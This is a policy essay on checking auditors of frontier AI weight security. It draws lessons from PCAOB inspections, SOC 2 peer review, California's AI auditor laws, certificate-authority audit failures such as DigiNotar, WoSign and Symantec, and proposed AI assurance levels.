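The PCAOB puts criticisms of the firm's own quality controls in a different part of the report, which it keeps private if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise it publishes the criticisms, as it did on 1 September with parts of two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix the problems, but a company choosing an auditor during those 12 months doesn't know about the criticisms.

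A private period would be easier to justify for security assessors. If an inspector announced that an assessor routinely overlooked backup copies of model weights, thieves would know what to look for at that assessor's clients. The clients would need time to check their backups before the announcement.

### What the deficiency rates mean

In the 2025 inspections, 8% of the Big Four audits that the PCAOB examined had Part I.A deficiencies. The rate was 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. Rates at the next two firms were much higher, at 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) reports that the rate across all firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. PCAOB staff reported further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025, according to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates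 Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026).

A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's financial statements were wrong. Suppose Larkfield's assessor had checked only 4 departed employees instead of 40, and found that every account had been closed on time. Its clean opinion might be correct, but it would have had too little evidence to give one. An audit may also be poor even if inspectors find no deficiency, because they read only parts of each file.

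The rates also don't show what share of all audits are deficient, since inspectors seek out risky ones. Although it represents the audit profession, the Center for Audit Quality is right to caution in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

The Big Four's rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023 and 20% in 2024, then fell to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that the latest drop was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. The author suspects that the PCAOB's board, or less probably the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. The reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, whereas all four had the same date the year before. A long dispute over EY's findings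 would explain the delay, though the author admits that this is speculation.

The calculation makes luck unlikely only if the inspectors chose audits the same way in both years. If they chose fewer risky ones in 2025, the rate would have fallen even if the audits were no better and nobody interfered. The Big Four's rate was also only 12% in 2020, so 8% is less unusual than it looks in a comparison that starts in 2022. Companies could learn more by asking their auditors for the draft findings, which auditors may share with a client's audit committee.

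### The PCAOB's position in 2026

The suspicion is plausible partly because the PCAOB has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant, and board members' salaries fell by roughly half. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and penalties halved to around $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding told audit firms there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

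The PCAOB still has its legal powers and must inspect firms and publish reports. Its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). He also wants a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerage firms. Inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*). The regulator still seems to be finding problems, although many brokers' auditors are small firms with much less political influence than the Big Four.

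An inspector of AI security assessors could come under similar pressure, since a few rich developers would have a stake in its findings. It would be better able to resist if it had a fixed source of income and if no single official could dismiss its members at will.

### Evidence that inspection improves audits

Some countries, including China, kept PCAOB inspectors out, which let Lamoreaux (2016) compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences did not exist before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the auditors open to inspection had been better all along. But countries that admit inspectors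 may also have tightened their own rules around the same time.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) studied investors' reactions instead. The first inspections affected companies' accounts at different times, depending on the auditor and when the company's financial year ended. Once a company's audit came under the new system, its share price responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses, as would be expected if investors trusted the figures more. Investors could have gained confidence without any improvement in the audits, so this study is weaker evidence about auditors' behaviour than Lamoreaux's.

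Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that inspection changes audits. The evidence that longer audit reports change them is weaker, since few audit partners reported changing their procedures in response. An assessor probably has more reason to be careful if an expert might read its working papers than if it must write an extra paragraph for the public.

### The leak of inspection targets to KPMG

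Inspection works much less well if the firm knows which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The first came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired, and later ones came from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff reviewed some of the listed audits and improved the working papers after the firm had signed its opinions.

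The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and its auditors' cheating on internal training exams.

AI security has few experts, and they may move between developers, assessors and any future inspector, so a similar leak is plausible. Assessors could make such a leak less useful by locking their working papers when they sign the attestation letter. On the same day, they could give the inspector a hash of the papers, which is a short code computed from the files that changes if anybody alters them. The inspector could then detect later changes without having received any secrets.

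### Peer review of SOC 2 auditors

The PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 examinations, which aren't audits of listed companies' accounts. They fall under the AICPA's peer review programme, which is related to the system that passed Andersen. Every three years, an accounting firm hires another firm to review its work. The reviewer chooses a sample of engagements and reads the working papers in confidence. If the firm examines service providers' controls, the sample must include one of those examinations. The reviewer then grades the firm as pass, pass with deficiencies or fail.

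An audit firm could therefore look for a lenient reviewer, much as Larkfield could look for a lenient assessor. The programme's administrators limit this by approving reviewers and checking some of their work. State regulators often receive the grade, but the AICPA publishes it only for certain firms, including those that agree to publication. The public doesn't learn which SOC 2 reports the reviewer examined.

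### Accreditation of ISO certifiers

For ISO certificates, an accreditation body such as ANAB checks the certifier. Four standards govern the chain:

| Standard | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of any kind of management system |
| ISO/IEC 27006-1 | Certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 27001 certificates |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates |

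The accreditation body's staff read a sample of the certifier's client files and accompany its auditors on some visits. A certifier can't go back and improve a visit, as KPMG did with its files, but its auditors may work more carefully when they know they are being watched. The last check is on the accreditation bodies themselves, which review one another under international agreements.

| | PCAOB inspection | AICPA peer review | ISO accreditation |
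|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the files | PCAOB staff | A reviewer that the audit firm hires | The accreditation body |
| Who sees the evidence | Inspectors, the board and sometimes the SEC | The reviewer, and administrators who check its work | The accreditation body's assessors |
| What the public learns | Serious failures at each firm, without clients' names | At most, the review report and its grade | Whether the certifier is accredited, and for which standards |

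Only PCAOB reports give the public any detail about what an auditor did wrong. A customer comparing two SOC 2 auditors may have no information except their reputations and a pass that most firms receive.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations and similar audits. In March 2026 TechCrunch reported accusations by an anonymous writer who claimed to have seen leaked reports on many of Delve's customers. The writer accused Delve of giving customers fabricated evidence, including records of board meetings and tests that never took place. The writer also alleged that Delve had drafted the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms had approved them with little or no checking.

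Delve denied this and called the accusations misleading. It said that it does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors give the opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It described the allegedly fabricated evidence as templates for customers to adapt to their own procedures.

Whether or not the accusations are true, they are a useful test of the checks on SOC 2 auditors. A peer reviewer might not arrive for up to three years and would then read only a sample of the firm's files. Invented board minutes can look convincing in a file. To expose them, the reviewer would have to ask the company's directors whether they had met, which goes beyond an ordinary review of working papers.

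Comparing reports on different companies would take less work. If 50 unrelated companies had the same test results in the same words, an inspector would have good reason to investigate. But each customer of a compliance platform normally sees only its own report, and confidentiality agreements stop readers from pooling them. An inspector with access to all of an auditor's reports could compare them in an afternoon without learning much about any one company's defences.

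### California's registry of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. The first, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit of Larkfield's weight security might count if a state law required the controls, but probably not if Larkfield commissioned it only to reassure customers.

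Under AB 1405, registered auditors must be independent of the company they examine. They may not audit their own work, and no one conducting an audit may negotiate for a job with the company during it. A former employee of the company must wait 12 months before joining an audit of something they were responsible for there. The report to the company must state what the auditor couldn't examine, including any material gaps in access. AB 1405 doesn't require a public letter.

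Licensed accountants and their firms still have to register, but they can meet the rules on independence and the contents of reports by following their own professional standards. The California Board of Accountancy warned of overlapping oversight in 2025, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the Board of Accountancy investigates.

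For other auditors, the agency may investigate reports of misconduct and remove offenders from the registry, but it has no duty to inspect files routinely. A customer who never sees the working papers is unlikely to have anything to report, so the most useful complaints would probably come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) records that an earlier version of the bill expressly allowed auditors to show confidential information to organisations that carry out peer reviews. The final law has no such clause, so a reviewer who wanted to see Larkfield's file might need Larkfield's permission, unless the audit contract already allowed it.

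### Independent verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, creates a more demanding status, "independent verification organisation", for AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the criteria for this status and develop procedures for suspending or ending it. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, poor documentation and, unusually, lapses in the organisation's own cybersecurity. Such lapses matter for weight security because an assessor's files could be as useful to a thief as the developer's.

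An organisation may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fees can't depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding. It can redact details to protect cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also shows that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

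SB 813 lets the state choose its experts more carefully than AB 1405 does, but neither bill requires inspectors to re-examine the experts' work. Under SB 813, the expert organisation writes its own annual report.

### Whether California acted too soon

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called AB 1405 premature in 2025. They argued that the state was building an audit regime before there were settled standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight, and that inconsistent audits would be costly and could damage trust in auditing. They preferred to encourage voluntary assessments first, and worried that audits would expose confidential business information.

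Supporters replied that standards were unlikely to develop by themselves. TechEquity Action, a campaign group, argued that a new field "needs structure and standards to grow", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quoted the business groups' complaint that AI auditors lacked professional rules, and concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the absence of a framework for deciding who may conduct them. Both bills were attempts to create such a framework.

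The Chamber was right about one danger, that auditors may have no agreed standards to follow. AB 1405 requires them to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If nobody has agreed how to test defences against foreign intelligence services, an auditor can register and use its own method. Customers may also mistake registration for approval, even though the website must state that it isn't an endorsement.

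But the final law addresses part of the objection. The legislature moved the start date from 2027 to 2029, which leaves time to develop standards. Auditors must also submit descriptions of the standards they use and the basis for any claims about their methods. The agency will publish these descriptions with trade secrets redacted, so outsiders can compare auditors before a settled standard exists.

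The dispute continued after the signing. The software industry group BSA wanted California to build on national and international standards (MLex, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills, though they would prefer federal rules. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step, and that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations.

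Cost may explain why the registry relies on complaints. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, whereas the PCAOB's annual fee brings in $306 million. The PCAOB oversees far more audits, but regularly inspecting expert work is bound to cost more than running a website and answering complaints.

### Re-examining an audit of weight security

Rival assessors would have the skills to re-examine the audit of Larkfield, but they might want Larkfield as a client or owe the original auditor a favour. A government agency could use staff with security clearances, but political pressure could affect its findings, as critics fear has happened at the PCAOB. The non-profit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose might avoid both problems if it had secure funding and hired a few people with clearances. Powerful readers of attestation letters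 can also help by rejecting auditors they no longer trust, as browser makers have done.

Whoever inspects the assessor's work could check most of it without seeing sensitive details. To judge whether the assessor sampled departed employees fairly, the inspector needs the list and the selection method, with code numbers in place of names. The inspector can check, without a map of the network, that the assessor compared the export log with network records. Only a few questions, such as whether the assessor found every copy of the weights, require sensitive details. The inspector could examine those details in a secure room at Larkfield and take no copies away.

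If ten assessors had seen Larkfield's defences, sending two inspectors would raise the number of outsiders who knew about them to 12. Keeping all the auditors' working papers in one office would be much more dangerous, because a thief could learn about every frontier developer's defences from a single break-in. California's rule that registered auditors keep their supporting documents for at least ten years creates a smaller version of this risk at each auditor. Auditors should at least encrypt old network plans and store them offline.

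The inspector should choose its files only after the assessor has signed and locked them. Suppose an assessor audits five developers a year and does one of those audits carelessly each year. An inspector who re-examines one file a year at random has a 20% chance of picking the careless one in any given year, and a 59% chance of picking at least one over four years. With two files a year, the chances are 40% and 87%. The inspector could still miss the poor work in a file it picks, so it should repeat some of the tests on the original logs.

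California might be able to require such inspections without passing another law, because AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards on auditors' competence and conduct. But licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules are exempt from those further standards. So if Larkfield hired a large accounting firm, the only routine check on the audit might still be a peer review by a firm the auditor had chosen.

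## Public audit letters for the web's certificate authorities

For years, browser makers have relied on public audit letters about the security of certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. They have rejected some of these companies, and an auditor, that they no longer trusted. Like frontier AI developers, certificate authorities hold digital secrets that an intruder could use to do great harm, and outsiders can't see how well the companies guard those secrets.

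### What a certificate authority does

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a small file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues this file after checking that the applicant controls the domain, and signs it with its own secret key. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, called a root store, and accepts a certificate if it can trace the signature back to one of them.

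Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority puts the users of every website at risk. An intruder who can use its signing key can make a certificate for an email service, intercept traffic to that service and read people's passwords without most users noticing.

Browser makers set the conditions for certificate authorities because few people could name the authorities their browsers trust. The CA/Browser Forum's *Audit Criteria* normally require a qualified auditor to follow either WebTrust, a programme run by the Canadian accountancy body, or criteria from the European standards organisation ETSI. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, requires audits at least once a year, and they must cover the whole period from the creation of a signing key until Firefox stops trusting it.

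### What the public letter contains

Several browser makers share the Common CA Database, or CCADB, where authorities must publish their letters within 92 days of the end of the audit period. Its policy, CCADB (2026), lists 14 items that a letter must cover where they apply. Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements* adds that a letter can identify sites by state or province without disclosing each site's purpose.

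| Subject | In the public letter | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A code that identifies each of the authority's own certificates | Network plans and system settings |
| Sites | Which ones the auditor did and did not examine | Which ones store signing keys |
| Criteria | Names and versions of the standards, and of the authority's published rules | Most of the controls that the auditor tested |
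| Problems | Incidents that occurred or were still open during the period, and the auditor's findings | Individual tests and their results |
| Auditor | The firm, and the team's training and experience | Working papers |

Auditors may not soften a breach of the criteria by calling it a "recommendation" or an "observation". The letters must follow a set format so that software can check details such as dates and certificate codes. D-Trust (2026), a German certificate authority, had to file a public incident report after uploading its letters 12 days late.

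Browser makers do not usually remove an authority over a qualified opinion alone. This makes an honest letter less dangerous for the authority, so it is less tempted to look for an auditor who will give it a clean one.

### DigiNotar in 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for businesses and government services. In De Bruijn's *Independent Auditors' Report* (2008), PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) accepted management's claim that DigiNotar's controls were effective, except that the company had left a required field out of some certificates. PwC later certified that DigiNotar's management system met two ETSI standards. When someone asked in September 2011 whether DigiNotar had a current audit at the time of that summer's attack, Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson (2011) pointed to this certification.

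The best account of the attack is *Black Tulip*, a report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). It found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its most protected network on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder could do this without copying the signing keys, because some were active in the device that held them, and it would sign whatever the compromised servers sent.

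DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after a broken automated check started working again. It cancelled the false certificates it knew about but did not tell Mozilla. A report dated 27 July described two compromised certificate servers, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight.

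One false certificate, for Google's websites, was still valid. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from the Chrome browser, which made extra checks on Google's certificates. By then attackers had used the certificate against people at almost 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled and the intruder had tampered with the logs.

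Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced that DigiNotar would be permanently removed from Firefox, citing the company's failure to notify, the unknown extent of the breach and the use of false certificates in real attacks. Mozilla had at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because officials thought they were safe. It withdrew the exemption within days, after the government examined DigiNotar and reversed that assessment. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

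PwC's 2008 letter covers a period that ended more than two years before the attack, so it isn't evidence that PwC overlooked the weaknesses the intruder used. The later certificate is harder to defend. The Dutch telecoms regulator found that DigiNotar had broken one of the two ETSI standards on quite a few points. According to SecurityWeek, Fox-IT found basic faults, including a weak password, unpatched web servers and no secure central log. Some of these may have appeared after PwC's visit, but an auditor who looked for them wouldn't have needed special expertise to find them.

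### Certificate Transparency

After the DigiNotar attack, nobody could list all the false certificates. Certificate Transparency, a system that Google started, makes such a list possible. An authority usually sends a draft of each certificate to a public log before issuing it. The log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority puts in the finished certificate. Any domain owner can then search the logs for certificates that carry its domain names.

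The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but can't secretly change or delete them. An operator computes a hash of each certificate, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the whole list. Any change to an old entry would alter that final hash. To prove that a certificate is in the list, the operator supplies one hash for each round of pairing, or about 30 for a list of a billion certificates.

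Chrome warns users about website certificates that lack this evidence. *Chrome Policy Update 2026* (2026), by the certificate seller Certera, reports that Google also told authorities to log every website certificate by 15 June 2026. The logs can't prevent a false certificate, and somebody has to search them to find one. The logs also don't record whether the authority properly checked who was applying.

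### WoSign and StartCom in 2016

The logs soon exposed a deception by the Chinese authority WoSign. Browser makers were phasing out SHA-1, an ageing hash function, and authorities could not use it in new certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, but the authority writes that date itself. WoSign issued a certificate dated 20 December 2015 that contained a log timestamp from 18 January 2016, so it must have backdated the certificate. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* gives three cases with such proof and estimates that there were about 67 in all. Many of the others were dated on a Sunday when WoSign's staff would not normally have been at work.

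WoSign's auditor was the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young (EY). In its letter, EY reported 1,132 certificates that used SHA-1 and would remain valid for too long, and 392 with duplicate serial numbers. EY also wrote that WoSign had acted to stop the duplicates from recurring, but WoSign issued more later in 2015.

Outsiders found worse problems. A researcher obtained a certificate for a university because WoSign let applicants prove control of a website through parts of a server that ordinary users could also open. Stephen Schrauger, who controlled only a personal page hosted by GitHub, obtained a certificate for github.com. WoSign cancelled the GitHub certificates the next day but did not fix the underlying fault for two months. Neither problem appeared in WoSign's next audit letter.

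WoSign's chief executive thought these faults were too technical for most auditors to find. Mozilla replied that WoSign had a duty to disclose them to the auditor, which is fair, since WoSign knew about both. EY had less excuse for missing other mistakes. In April 2015, WoSign had put missing or incorrect policy codes in all or most of its certificates, so even a tiny sample would probably have revealed the error. WoSign also appeared to be running software almost five years out of date. An outsider noticed the version number in a screenshot in WoSign's incident report.

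Mozilla also found that WoSign had secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli authority. The Register (2016) reported evidence that StartCom had backdated a certificate too, and quoted Mozilla's complaint that EY's Hong Kong office "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected".

Firefox stopped accepting certificates that both companies issued after 21 October 2016 but continued to accept older ones, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). Mozilla also refused further audits from EY's Hong Kong office, which is still the only auditor listed as refused in Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance*.

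WoSign tried to return in 2017 with a security review by the firm Cure53. Browser makers received the full report, and the public got a summary. Palmer (2017), a participant in Mozilla's public discussions, objected that the summary revealed only that the reviewers had found faults and WoSign had fixed them. Without knowing what the faults were, readers could not judge whether the company had changed the habits that got it into trouble.

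### Symantec and its Korean partner in 2017

Symantec, a much larger authority, let four partner companies, including CrossCert in South Korea, check applicants and issue certificates in its name. In its *Report of the Independent Accountant* for the year to June 2016, Ernst & Young examined CrossCert's claim that effective controls kept it in line with its published practices. Symantec described the auditor's opinion as unqualified.

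In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, a software developer who monitored the public logs, reported suspicious certificates from CrossCert. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the investigation eventually confirmed that CrossCert had improperly issued 127 certificates. Some contained domain names that neither CrossCert nor Symantec controlled, and others listed "test" as the organisation's name. CrossCert's staff had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

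An auditor testing a sample could have missed these certificates by chance, while someone searching the logs can examine every entry. CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 certificates that Symantec had to recheck. If 127 out of 10,000 were faulty, an auditor who tested 60 at random would have a 46% chance of finding none.

CrossCert could issue certificates under several Symantec roots, the top-level certificates that browsers trust, but the audit did not cover all of them. Symantec later learned that CrossCert had narrowed the scope to save money. A mailing-list participant quoted Symantec's complaint that EY's Korean office had changed its story. According to Symantec, the office first said that CrossCert had not disclosed all the certificates it used for issuing, then that CrossCert had disclosed them but had limited which ones the auditor would sample.

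Symantec could have spotted the gap by comparing the letter with its own records. It relied on these audits to check whether its partners followed the rules, but it didn't read them carefully enough. The auditor of another partner, Certsuperior, did report untrained staff and an insecure network. Symantec made the company fix the problems but didn't recheck the certificates Certsuperior had already issued.

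Browser makers had also been slow to act when audits reported problems. Symantec's 2015 audits disclosed that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that staff had made test certificates for other companies' domains. One of these, for www.google.com, had appeared in the public logs. Mozilla raised no objection when it received the audits, and later accepted that it could not fairly punish Symantec just for the qualified opinions.

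In 2016 Symantec split its audit year in two. The audits for the first half found many of the same problems as before, while those for the second half were mostly clean. Mozilla suspected that Symantec wanted to avoid a qualified opinion covering the entire year. Because of the rule against gaps between audit periods, readers could still see the first half's problems, but Symantec also had better letters for the second half.

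Symantec closed its partner programme. Several browser makers agreed to withdraw trust gradually, which gave websites time to replace their certificates. Mozilla scheduled the first rejections of older certificates for May 2018 and the removal of Symantec's roots for October. Mozilla later opened a public file on EY's Korean office, wthayer's *Ernst & Young (Hanyoung) Korea*, but did not add the office to its list of refused auditors.

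### Why stolen weights are harder to notice

To impersonate Google, an attacker has to show a false certificate to somebody's browser, and may have to enter it in a public log first, but a thief who copies Larkfield's weights can run the model on private computers without showing it to anyone. Larkfield might recognise its model if the thief sold access to it, but a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to sell access.

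Outsiders can therefore catch a careless auditor of certificate authorities by comparing the audit letter with the certificates the authority issued, and over several years they can see which auditors miss the most. They couldn't catch Larkfield's assessor this way, because if nobody knows of a theft, Larkfield may have excellent defences or may have failed to notice one.

Larkfield could use one part of the technique by publishing a daily hash of its log of weight exports. Like a hash of the assessor's working papers, this would reveal later tampering, such as the DigiNotar intruder's changes to that company's logs. It would not reveal a copy of the weights that was never logged.

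### The power of a few readers

Browser makers could force certificate authorities to take the letters seriously because an authority is almost worthless if browsers reject its certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt about three weeks after browsers began rejecting its certificates. No single Larkfield customer has that power, though a few large customers or cloud providers might if they refused to do business with Larkfield without an acceptable letter.

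Some people found this power alarming. Ken Dawber complained in a comment on Mozilla's announcement about DigiNotar that one organisation was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent customers would suffer. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. This is less convincing when every major browser rejects the same company, but waiting to reject DigiNotar would have left far more people exposed to false certificates.

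Browser makers also have to avoid punishing authorities for reporting breaches. Another authority, Comodo, suffered a similar attack earlier in 2011 and reported it immediately. Mozilla blocked the false certificates and kept Comodo in its root store. If Mozilla had removed Comodo as well, other authorities would have had more reason to hide their breaches.

Public discussion made the decisions easier to check. Mozilla published its list of suspected problems at WoSign and Symantec, with the companies' replies and its own conclusions. It withdrew two accusations against Symantec for lack of evidence but left them visible, crossed out. Anyone can open a public file on an auditor who missed something, though Mozilla may close it without replying. Mozilla acknowledges that no public inspection lets it easily compare auditors' performance.

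### More detailed reports from 2027

In April 2026, Mozilla proposed that authorities also obtain a confidential report on their controls. Ben Wilson explained in *MRSP 3.1* (2026) that the usual letters contain an opinion but often too little detail about the controls or how the auditor tested them. Aaron Gable, who took part in the discussion, feared audits would become much more expensive but thought the industry would benefit from more detail. According to Wilson's *Preliminary Report* (2026), authorities that answered a Mozilla survey in May also worried about the workload and inconsistent reports.

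Mozilla adopted the change in June and describes the new policy in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). The new reports resemble SOC 2 reports and must describe the system's boundaries, the controls, each kind of test and its results, and anything the auditor left out. The requirement applies to audit periods that start on or after 1 July 2027, so the first full-year reports can't appear until the second half of 2028.

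The public won't see these reports, and Mozilla won't routinely collect them. An authority must hand over its latest report within 30 days if Mozilla asks, for example after an incident, and must not sign an audit contract that prevents this. Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Frequently Asked Questions* allows limited redactions where details would increase the risk of an attack, if Mozilla can still understand the findings.

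Mozilla is also making authorities publish more precise rules. By July 2027 they must replace words such as "promptly" and "periodically" with definite limits wherever they reasonably can. This will make it harder for an authority to relax its own criteria unnoticed.

Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Guidance* advises auditors to leave out firewall settings, internet addresses, source code and penetration test reports. Leaving out penetration test reports can keep important warnings from readers, though, because the clearest warnings at Equifax were in its penetration tests.

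## What AI companies let outside reviewers see and publish

Mozilla can demand a detailed report because certificate authorities need to be included in Firefox. Reviewers of frontier AI developers have mostly had to negotiate with each company over what they may see and publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let several reviewers work inside their companies. These reviews mainly examine how AI models behave and whether the developer would notice misbehaviour. Very little of the work concerns stolen weights, but an assessor of weight security would also have to negotiate access and publication.

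### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how closely an auditor examined a developer. The levels depend partly on the auditor's access to the models. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access reveals all of them.

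| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, an organisation chart, written statements from the company | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computer use, past incidents, interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026 |
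| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and anything else that causes concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet |

Auditors at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but would probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

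They want every report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and to list the assumptions behind its findings. The findings would lapse once any of those assumptions stopped being true. If Larkfield moved its model weights to a third data centre, a letter about the first two would expire at once instead of staying on Larkfield's website for the rest of the year.

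Model theft falls under information security, one of four kinds of risk that these audits should cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may guard its public service well while leaving its stored model weights exposed. They write that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware.

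An AAL-1 audit would do little to achieve this, because it concentrates on one AI system and relies heavily on the company's own statements. Much of the extra access at higher levels is also to models. Larkfield's assessor could read every answer its model ever gave without learning who can copy the model. To learn that, the assessor needs export logs and staff records. The records of computer use available at AAL-2 might also reveal a cluster that Larkfield forgot to mention.

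### Checking a company against its own rules

Homewood and colleagues consider a narrower review, which checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the published policy for managing catastrophic risks that 12 companies had by May 2025. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the policy is good enough, so a company can comply fully with an undemanding one.

No type of firm is an obvious choice for this work. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance reviews and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR rate high on AI expertise and medium on handling secrets, but have no experience of compliance reviews. Security audit firms rate high on handling secrets and low on AI expertise. Their low AI expertise probably matters less for the security of model weights, since many of the controls, such as closing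 accounts, are the same as at any other company.

Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also outside inquiries, monitoring systems and code |
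| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What key outsiders learn privately | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |

The minimalist package would hardly help a customer, because Larkfield could announce a review even if the reviewer had read only its policies and found that staff ignored them.

Interviews are valuable because employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. Others hold back because they fear retaliation or breaching their contracts. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which would be hard to provide if the company had to approve each conversation.

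### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like" access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons for not publishing all the evidence: some of it would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will instead see this evidence in confidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

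Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

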